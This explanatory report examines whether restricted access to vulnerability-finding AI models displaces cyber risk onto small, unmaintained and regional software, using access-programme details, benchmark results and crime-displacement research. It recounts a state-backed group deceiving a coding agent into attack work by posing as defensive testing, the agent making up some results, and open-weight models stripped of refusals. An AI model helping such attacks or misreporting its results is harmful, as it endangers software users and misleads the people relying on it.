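# Does restricted defensive AI access displace risk onto unprotected software?

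## What would it mean for defensive AI to displace risk?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. Finding one used to take a skilled researcher weeks. AI models now do much of that work for anyone who can run them, including attackers, so some developers have held back their most capable models. Under restricted defensive access, a developer gives a capable vulnerability-finding model only to approved organisations or people, for defensive work. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of large firms and open-source organisations under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own code first.

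In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that its partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can reach worldwide. That still leaves out a great deal of software, such as a booking system written by three people, a library whose author lost interest years ago, or a tax program that only one country uses. The worry is that securing the big products leaves people who depend on other software worse off. "Worse off" can mean several things, and the evidence for each differs.

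### The life of a vulnerability

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, divides the handling of a software flaw into six phases. Someone discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a fix. Then the public learns of the flaw, and the people who run the software install the fix. The vendor has a good deal of control over the middle phases but very little over those at either end.

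A flaw in WordPress, the free program that runs about a third of the world's websites, went through all six phases in the summer of 2026. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, searched the WordPress code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), the search took roughly ten hours and $25 of computing, and found a way for someone without a password to take control of a site. Kues reported it to the WordPress security team. The release notes from WordPress (2026) also credit a separate team with reporting one of the two flaws that the attack combines, so at least two groups had found all or part of the attack before that release.

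WordPress published the fix on 17 July and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Anyone could then compare the new code with the old and see what had changed, which could help attackers find the flaw. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre RSOC, puts the first attacks about an hour and a half after the release. The firewall company Wordfence reports in *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) that it saw the first probes of its customers' sites at 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt to exploit the database flaw thirteen minutes later, though some of the earliest traffic may have come from researchers.

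Installation lagged, as it usually does. Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that in mid-August about 18% of the affected sites that the security firm Defiant checked still lacked the fix. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it is second-hand and Falcon Internet, a hosting firm, gets the date of the fix wrong by a day.

Around the time of disclosure, a flaw normally also gets a CVE record, an entry in the international public list of software vulnerabilities. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an authorised organisation, often the vendor, reserves a number, and the eventual record describes the flaw and the affected product. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the record is ideally published at the same time as the first disclosure, but this doesn't always happen. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*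 (Ullrich, 2026) notes that the WordPress flaw had no number when Searchlight Cyber announced it, and that many flaws in WordPress plugins never get one. For Linux, a contributor to the Openwall mailing list (2026) put the usual delay at about a month after the fix reaches a public release.

These gaps matter because most counts of attacks start from CVE records. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and on 21 July it added both flaws used in the WordPress attack. The catalogue lists only flaws that have a CVE number, so it omits attacks on plugin flaws without one.

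Zero-day exploitation is the use of a flaw before it is publicly disclosed, when users have no warning and usually no fix. N-day exploitation is the use of a flaw after disclosure, against systems whose owners have not updated. The WordPress attacks just described were n-day attacks. A few months earlier, researchers at Searchlight Cyber used AI to help find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web servers. They then learned that attackers had already been exploiting one of them as a zero-day for two months.

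Inconsistent use of the term "zero-day" causes confusion. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google's threat analysts (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), sets the cutoff at the release of a patch instead of at disclosure. Anthropic uses the term more loosely for any flaw the software's developers did not know about, so a model can find thousands of zero-days even if no one has been attacked through them.

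A vendor that uses defensive AI to find a flaw in its own software before attackers do can prevent a zero-day attack. But the discovery does not protect owners who never install the fix, and it may give attackers an n-day attack they did not have before.

### The software outside

Three sorts of software are likely to sit outside a programme of this kind.

Long-tail software consists of products and projects that each have few users, a small vendor or few maintainers (the people, often unpaid, who review and release an open-source project's code). An extreme example is bidorbuy Store Integrator, a plugin that the hosting company Liquid Web lists with "50+" installations. Wordfence's *The World’s Leading Quality WordPress Vulnerability Intelligence Provider* (2025) reports that 73.8% of the 3,016 WordPress flaws one rival had disclosed that year were in software with fewer than 1,000 active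 installations. Wordfence was making a sales point about its competitor's priorities, but the count fairly reflects how many small products there are to search.

Unmaintained software, such as old versions of the web programming language PHP, is still in use but no longer gets security fixes. When the PHP project fixed two severe flaws in October 2026, The Hacker News reported updates for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but a server still running 7.4 had no update to install. The CVE list has a tag for such cases, UNSUPPORTED-WHEN-ASSIGNED, which board members discuss in the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*.

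Regional software has most of its users in one country or language area. South Korean government offices, for example, widely use the word processor Hangul, which is almost unknown outside the country.

The three categories overlap. The bidorbuy plugin may belong to all of them, since it connects online shops to a South African marketplace and Liquid Web listed it with a critical flaw and no fix. The categories differ in who could fix a flaw. A long-tail project has an author who might act on a good report, given time or money. Unmaintained software has nobody to receive the report, so users have to upgrade, remove the program or find someone to adopt it. A regional vendor may be large and competent, and lack only access to the model. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the first study of Project Glasswing's effects, notes that Anthropic's terms exclude companies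 under Chinese or Russian control.

Vulnerabilities in regional software are also harder to see from outside the region. Mosk found that 122 of 2,099 vulnerabilities in Chinese firms' products over a recent twelve months appeared only in China's national database. Only ten Russian vendors had any CVE record between January 2024 and October 2026.

### Three claims about displaced risk

People who say that restricted access displaces risk may mean any of the following:

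1. Attackers redirect their effort to other software, because the protected software has become harder to attack.

2. Protected software improves while the rest does not, so an exposure gap opens, even if no attacker changes targets.

3. Fixes made for protected software reveal flaws in systems that nobody updates.

Only redirected effort is displacement in the strict sense. The term comes from criminology, where Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for US police, defines it as the relocation of crime to another place, time, target, offence or tactic as a result of some effort at prevention. The last part of the definition does the work. Crime that would have risen in the next street anyway has not been displaced there. (The opposite spillover, in which the next street becomes safer too, is diffusion of benefits.)

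Charrier and colleagues forecast something close to displacement a month before Glasswing began. They predicted that attackers would turn to broader techniques and more diverse targets as some vendors made browsers and phones harder to exploit. Evidence of displacement would be a fall in attacks on protected products, followed by a larger rise in attacks on unprotected ones than would have happened anyway. The strongest evidence would be a group of attackers that lost its way into a browser and then looked for one into an accounting package. A rise in attacks on small vendors is poor evidence by itself, because attackers have AI too. If finding a flaw costs $25, they can afford to search obscure software that wasn't worth searching before, and attacks on it would rise even if no large vendor had improved its defenses.

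An exposure gap can open without any change in attackers' behaviour, and the WordPress flaw produced a small one. Wordfence gave paying customers a firewall rule against the attack on 17 July and scheduled the same rule for free users on 16 August. For that month, among sites without the update, those of free users were more exposed than those of paying customers. Across whole vendors, the evidence would be a widening difference in how quickly flaws are found and fixed inside and outside the programmes. The difference would have to widen because the gap itself is old. *Vulnerability Finding*, an essay from early 2026, observes that most software never received the attention that the premier projects did. Counts of disclosed flaws are an awkward measure of the difference, because a vendor that discloses twice as many may have cleaned up its code or may have had more flaws to find.

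If a fix reveals a flaw to attackers, a burst of attacks should follow the release, use the flaw it removed and succeed only against copies that lack the update. The WordPress case in July fits this pattern closely. A fix can also expose other products, because programmers copy shared code into their own, and fixing the original reveals the flaw in every copy that hasn't been updated. When Google's Brotli compression library needed a repair in the autumn of 2026, the vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026) warned that applications carrying their own copy of the decoder would each need a separate update.

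It is harder to judge how much harm to blame on the fix. Attackers had found the cPanel flaw without a patch to guide them, and two teams had reported parts of the WordPress attack before any fix existed. Criminals would have learned of some of these flaws anyway. A published fix plausibly helps them learn of a flaw sooner and lets many more attackers exploit it at once.

### Moved attacks and moved harm

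Even if attackers do move, prevention may still have worked. Guerette gives the example of a project that cuts crime by 100 offences in the target area while 50 more occur nearby. Displacement offsets half the reduction, but there are still 50 fewer offences overall.

The average harm per attack can also change. Let *d* be the number of new attacks elsewhere for each attack prevented, and *r* the average harm of a moved attack relative to a prevented one. Total harm falls if *d* × *r* is less than 1. In Guerette's case *d* is 0.5, so the moved offences would have to be more than twice as harmful as the prevented ones for the project to increase total harm.

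The total doesn't show who bears the losses, however. If each of the 100 prevented attacks would have cost a large company $10,000, and each of the 50 moved attacks costs a dental practice $10,000, total damage drops from $1 million to $500,000. The dental practices bear the entire $500,000, though they would otherwise have lost nothing.

Guerette calls displacement benign when it leaves less harm than before, as when offences are spread over a larger pool of victims, and malign when it makes matters worse, as when offences shift onto more vulnerable people. If attackers moved from a few very large products to thousands of small ones, the displacement could easily have both effects, since an attack on each small product would reach fewer victims, but those victims are less likely to have anyone looking after their computers. Catalogues of exploited flaws can't show which effect is larger,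 because they list each flaw once regardless of how many machines were attacked through it.

### Worse off than under what?

To claim that restricted access harmed someone is to compare the actual world with one in which the developer chose differently. There are at least three such worlds, and whether restricted access harmed a small vendor outside the programme can depend on which one we compare against.

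Compared with a world in which nobody gets the model, the vendor is worse off only if attackers turn to its product or someone else's fix exposes a flaw in it. The exposure gap alone does not harm the vendor, because its code is no worse than it would have been. This is probably the comparison most people have in mind, but it will not stay relevant for long. Anthropic wrote in April that such capabilities would soon spread, and by July another company's model had found the WordPress flaw for very little money.

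If the alternative is access for everyone, the gap is a real loss because the vendor has missed fixes it could have made. But attackers would have had the model on the same day, so the vendor gains only if it can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. That is doubtful for much of the long tail. Wordfence's *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 747 reported vulnerabilities still unpatched at the end of the first quarter, and projects that leave known flaws open would gain little from a better way of finding new ones.

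The remaining alternative is a general release some months later, with no early access for anybody. This is the least discussed of the three and perhaps the most realistic, since Anthropic's stated goal is eventually to deploy models of this class at scale. The small vendor's own code would be in much the same state on release day with or without early access. With early access, however, the large products would have had months of repairs by then, which may make the small one look more attractive to attackers, and the flaws in any code they share with it would have been published.

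Mosk's estimates match none of these worlds exactly. They compare firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that had weaker AI tools over the same months. This comparison can show that the chosen firms did better than the others. To tell whether anyone else ended up worse off than they otherwise would have been, we would need evidence about attacks on software not covered by the restricted access.

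## Who has the strongest vulnerability-finding AI, and who does not?

In April 2026 a small software vendor had no obvious way to get access to Anthropic's strongest model for finding vulnerabilities. By December it could apply through a form and expect an answer in about two days. Far more vendors were therefore outside the access programmes in spring than are now. Attackers' options also improved over those months, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, became much better at exploiting flaws.

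### From fifty organisations to an application form

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with twelve organisations, including itself. Most were large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, but the group also included a bank, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme.

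About 150 more organisations joined on 2 June, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting organisations by the potential harm of an attack is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out nearly all long-tail software, such as a booking system with a few hundred customers, however many vulnerabilities that software has.

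The choice of countries was also narrow. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats a Financial Times list: the UK and eight other European countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

A week later, Anthropic began selling one model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards passed flagged cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was sold only to vetted defenders and infrastructure operators. Both versions cost $10 per million input tokens, so vetting rather than price determined who could use Mythos 5.

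From 21 August, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They received a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but could not give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes most of the risk to direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source projects.

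The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. That programme had loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models for vetted security teams. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes the merged version's three tiers as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
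|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

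Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Anthropic also made the model available to verified US public-sector teams on a government cloud at the end of that month, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

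Safeguards still block some work, and how much depends on the access tier. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's own results on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. Safeguards stopped the publicly available model at the first request every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50. A small vendor probably loses little from the blocks on Defense Access, since it wants to find and confirm flaws in its own product and doesn't need to combine them into an attack on a network.

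A vendor that never applies can still ask a public Claude model to review code or patch a known problem. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says these models "block most cyber work", and the company acknowledges that the safeguards still sometimes stop legitimate secure coding.

Price has become less of an obstacle. In July Anthropic said the verification programme was free to join. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Glasswing participants were to pay for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out.

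### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI also vets its users, but it offers them separate cybersecurity models. OpenAI expanded its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April, a week after Glasswing began. infosecge's *The AI cyber race* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to more vetted professionals on 7 May. By August, the company called its security work Daybreak and had divided it into a Blue and a Red tier. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber that month for approved users only.

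The next model, GPT-6 Cyber, was even harder to get. OpenAI released it to a small number of approved customers on 5 November, according to Shao (2026), *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. According to *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, an organisation needs both membership of Daybreak Red and separate approval for the model. The entry lists the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times that of Mythos 5.2.

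OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, at the start of December. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), adds that eligible customers get early access and that OpenAI and Amazon will give up to $25 million in cloud credits to critical services. OpenAI has not announced a price or a date for wider release. Amazon cloud customers in the Blue tier get two of OpenAI's general models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, instead of the specialised one.

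OpenAI's public models refuse much of this work, and they have become stricter. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company applies tighter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) pointed out that AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Unlike a security firm choosing its customers, these companies have to trust each applicant they approve not to misuse or leak the access.

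### Who is still left out

Small vendors had almost no access until August, and most of the formal barriers were removed in October. The remaining barriers are mostly practical. A business has to verify its identity, turn on multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys. These requirements are manageable for a company with a security team, but a three-person company that writes booking software has to fit them around the rest of its work.

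Many small firms would rather pay someone else to do the work, but Anthropic's rules are stricter for companies that work on clients' systems. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A security company that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs separate permission for each service, and its staff must check the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

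Independent researchers can get Defense Access but nothing higher, so they can't use the programme for exploit development. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access. If it lacks an accreditation or a public record of finding flaws, it must show at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Researchers and firms of this size find many of the flaws in obscure products, so limiting their access also affects vendors who have never heard of the programme.

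Anthropic's terms exclude companies under Chinese or Russian control, so better security practices or a stronger application would not get them access. Some Chinese vendors may have a domestic alternative, since Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave selected security partners early access to its GLM-5.3 model in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Russian vendors can download Chinese open-weight models after release, but by then attackers can download them too.

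### Access that a government can withdraw

Even an approved foreign vendor depends on the US government's continued permission. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that this dependence is itself a national security risk. For example, in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. When Anthropic later announced that the controls on Mythos 5 had ended, it mentioned restored access only for "a set of US organizations".

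Most countries cannot solve the problem by training their own model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that about 90% of the relevant computing power is in two countries. They instead recommend combining partial remedies, including negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity, and open-weight models as a hedge.

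A vendor that lost access to Mythos would keep the fixes it had already made, but it would miss any new flaws that Mythos would find and the best available substitute would not. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves call the exposure prospective rather than immediate, because basic failings such as missing updates still account for most successful intrusions. The danger grows if the restricted models pull further ahead of the substitutes, or if a government withdraws access during an emergency.

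The risk of foreign organisations losing access has probably grown since June. Anthropic now checks the legal identity of everyone in its verification programme, so if another order came, it could cut off foreign organisations without disturbing American ones. That makes such an order easier to issue.

### The lead over open-weight models

Attackers who cannot pass vetting have two main substitutes for Mythos. They can try to get past the safeguards on a public model, or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Nobody monitors the second option, so how far open-weight models lag behind restricted ones is a rough measure of how long early access protects anyone.

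In summer 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. The best open-weight model in its comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On long simulated attacks, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, in November 2025. Searching one program for flaws is probably more like the narrow tasks than the long attacks, so four months may be the better estimate of how soon attackers gain the ability to find bugs.

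In July AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit when given a vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The tasks use 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

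Kimi K3, which anyone can download, came closer to the strongest closed models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Three months earlier, in April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a similar test, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

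These comparisons favor the closed models in one respect, because the testers switched off those models' safeguards. An attacker with an ordinary account would face them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations, so that attacker could well find it more useful even though it is the weaker model.

Test results disagree on how far GLM-5.3, which followed in August, trails the best closed models. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in open-source projects, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a broader index from the research group Epoch AI and finds that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, in roughly January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. The index is the better measure because it combines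 many tests and a developer cannot choose which one to advertise.

If the lag of six to seven months holds, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in October or November. It may take longer, because Epoch AI also found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it arrived. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was much shorter. AISI counts both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, among the largest jumps it has observed.

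Meanwhile, closed models have improved. The evaluation company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which is closer to Glasswing's work than ExploitBench is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard tasks from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any task in the hardest group.

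AISI spent five months building its newest test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

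The danger to unprotected software can change greatly even if the models attackers can run stay the same number of months behind the best ones. An obscure plugin is at risk if attackers can run a model good enough to break it, however capable the best models are. A model that fails against V8, which is some of the most closely examined code in the world, may still be able to break a program that nobody has ever audited.

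### What attackers can already use

Some attackers have used closed models without approval. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations, after passing the work off as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The agent also made up some of its results, so the operators had to check them by hand.

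Open-weight models remove the need for deception. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and NIST notes that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway. Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company withheld the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. This was a brief form of restricted defensive access, which ended when the weights became available for public download.

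Z.ai then released the weights of a smaller and cheaper model, GLM-5.3 Flash. The blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) warned that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time as a result. The model runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and others have already published copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. An individual with some savings could therefore search for flaws continuously.

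The warning is somewhat stronger than its evidence supports. jyn had no security scores for the Flash model and assumed it would do about as well as the full GLM-5.3 or a little worse. Removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable, and turning a flaw into a working attack may still require a skilled person. jyn concedes all of this but expects the obstacles to be temporary, which is plausible given how quickly open-weight models improved between June and August.

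Even the older GLM-5.2 was competitive at finding an ordinary kind of flaw in business software. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common mistake in web applications, in which a program gives a record to anyone who requests it by number without checking whether they are allowed to see it. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, while two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61%, so the tools around a model mattered more in this test than whether its weights were public. That gives some advantage to people with time to build good tools, and a well-funded criminal group is more likely to have that time than a volunteer maintainer.

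Finding software vulnerabilities takes less skill than it used to, at least for simple flaws. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop news reporter with no coding experience found a flaw in a WordPress plugin with more than 40,000 active installations. The reporter used two free AI models and took six hours. A third party confirmed the flaw within a day of receiving the report, and it now has a CVE record.

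This is a single case, and a reporter who had found nothing might not have written the article. The flaw was also limited, because an attacker would have to trick a logged-in administrator into triggering it. Otto doubts that it will become another PHP2Shell, a far more serious case in the PHP language. But the plugin is typical of the software that Glasswing's selection rule left out, and finding the flaw took only a laptop and no vetted account.

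## What happens to unprotected targets when others are protected?

Attackers can now search obscure software with little effort, but it doesn't follow that they will turn to it because large products have become harder to break. Police forces face a similar uncertainty when they put patrols or better locks in one district, since offenders may stop or go elsewhere. Criminologists have been trying to measure which of these happens since the 1970s.

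Each of the five kinds of displacement in Guerette's definition has a counterpart in software. An attacker who can no longer break into an up-to-date browser could attack users in a country where people update late (place), strike in the hours before users install a new fix (time), look for a flaw in an accounting package (target), trick an employee into revealing a password (method), or turn from spying to extortion (offence). Some criminologists add a sixth kind, in which new offenders take the place of those who gave up or went to prison. Guerette calls this replacement because no offender has moved.

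Only some of these changes would hurt people who rely on unprotected software. If browser attackers switched to sending fake emails, the maker of the accounting package would be no worse off. Showing that risk is displaced onto unprotected software therefore requires evidence that attackers adapt in ways that harm small vendors' users, not just that they adapt.

### Measuring crime that moves

A typical study of crime displacement compares three areas. The treated area gets the new patrols or locks. A buffer around it is where displaced crime would most likely turn up. A control area is similar to the treated area but out of reach of both the measure and any offenders it drives away, so it shows what would have happened without the measure.

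Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, combined the three into a single number, the weighted displacement quotient. Let *T*, *B* and *C* be the crime counts in the treated, buffer and control areas, with 1 for before and 2 for after:

WDQ = (B₂/C₂ − B₁/C₁) ÷ (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)

The denominator measures how much crime fell in the treated area relative to the control, and the numerator does the same for the buffer. Guerette's guide illustrates the quotient with a project in a poor neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners improved lighting and fencing, increased enforcement and worked with young people.

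| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after |
|---|---|---|
| Treated neighbourhood | 207 | 110 |
| Buffer | 178 | 157 |
| Control | 308 | 318 |

For every crime in the control area, the treated neighbourhood had 0.672 crimes before the project and 0.346 after it, a change of −0.326. The buffer's ratio went from 0.578 to 0.494, a change of −0.084. Dividing the buffer's change by the neighbourhood's gives a quotient of about 0.26. (The guide prints 0.411, which does not follow from its own figures.) A positive quotient means diffusion of benefits. The project seems to have prevented about one crime in the buffer for every four it prevented in the neighbourhood.

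If crime in the buffer had instead risen from 178 to 210, the quotient would have been −0.25, meaning that displacement into the buffer had offset about a quarter of the gain. A quotient of −1 would mean that displacement had cancelled the gain.

The quotient is less precise than it looks. The buffer in Lancashire had 21 fewer crimes, which could easily be normal variation from one period to the next. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, explains that the quotient does not allow a confidence interval to be calculated and proposes replacing it with the weighted displacement difference, which does. The quotient also becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero, as happens when the original measure had little effect.

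Whether researchers detect displaced crime depends largely on the size of the buffer they draw. They will miss crime that moves outside a buffer that is too small, and a few dozen extra crimes are hard to detect among the thousands in one that is too large. Offenders may also switch to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting, which researchers will miss whatever the buffer's size.

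### What the reviews found

Guerette and another criminologist, Kate Bowers, reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational prevention, which makes crime harder or less rewarding in a particular setting instead of trying to reform offenders. Of these evaluations, 102 included checks for displacement or diffusion, often of several kinds, which gave 572 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the size of the effects, the amount of crime that moved nearby tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

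Nearly half of the observations concern movement from place to place, where diffusion was more common (37%) than displacement (23%). For changes of target, the kind that matters most to small software vendors, displacement was more common (33%) than diffusion (24%). This rests on only 80 observations, with 26 cases of displacement and 19 of diffusion, so I would not rely much on the difference. But the usual summary of this research, that benefits spread about as often as crime moves, comes mainly from studies of streets and neighbourhoods.

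The percentages also don't measure how much crime moved in each case. The two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the underlying studies had weak designs. Two older reviews that Guerette cites differ in how they treat small amounts of displacement. John Eck's found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies, while René Hesseling's found none at all in only 40% of 55 studies. Both can be right if displacement is common but usually small.

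Guerette and Bowers left out most police operations. The main evidence on these comes from hot-spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the streets with the most crime. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes a systematic review by Braga and colleagues of 19 suitable studies, in which 20 of 25 tests showed an improvement. That review and a separate review of the American research both conclude that neighbouring streets benefit more often than they suffer.

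Blattman and colleagues were not convinced, because the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group and could easily miss a harmful spillover. Some studies covered only the nearest one or two blocks, and some measured the neighbouring streets after the extra patrols had ended.

In 2016 they ran a much larger experiment with the city of Bogotá, covering 1,919 streets, each a stretch between two intersections. The city randomly chose 756 of them for an extra 77 minutes of patrol a day, on top of the usual 92, and 201 for better lighting and clean-up. Some streets got both, and many got neither. The programme ran for eight months, and over that time they also followed 77,848 other streets within 250 metres.

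The programme prevented an estimated 100 or so crimes on the treated streets. Crime on nearby streets rose very slightly, but there were so many of these streets that the city's total rose by around 800 crimes, or 2%. Property crime rose by 990, while violent crime fell by 177. None of these totals is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between property and violent crime is. A firmer finding is that the programme appears not to have reduced the city's total crime by more than 2 or 3%.

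The difference between the two kinds of crime makes sense if displacement depends on how long a motive lasts. A burglar who needs money will still need it when one street is protected, whereas someone stopped from hitting a stranger in an argument will probably not look for another victim. Blattman and colleagues cite similar cases, including Mexican drug traffickers who moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased and drunk drivers in India who took routes around police checkpoints. Guerette likewise expects career criminals and people who steal for profit to move more readily than casual offenders. Ransomware gangs and state hackers have lasting motives, so the property-crime result is probably a better guide to their behaviour than an average over all crimes.

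Bogotá also shows how displacement can go unnoticed. The estimated rise on any one street was tiny and mattered only because there were tens of thousands of streets. If attackers spread their effort across thousands of small products, each vendor might see one extra attack every few years, and no vendor would have reason to think anything had changed.

### Hidden trackers and known models

Car theft is a closer analogy for software attacks than street patrols are, because thieves choose among models with different protection and many steal cars to sell the parts. Economists have studied the same anti-theft device in two countries and found opposite effects on cars without it.

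Installers hide Lojack, a small radio transmitter, in one of many possible places inside a car, and nothing on the outside shows that it is there. When the owner reports a theft, the police or the company can switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied its introduction in American cities, where any owner could buy one. Thieves could not tell which cars had it, so every car became riskier to steal.

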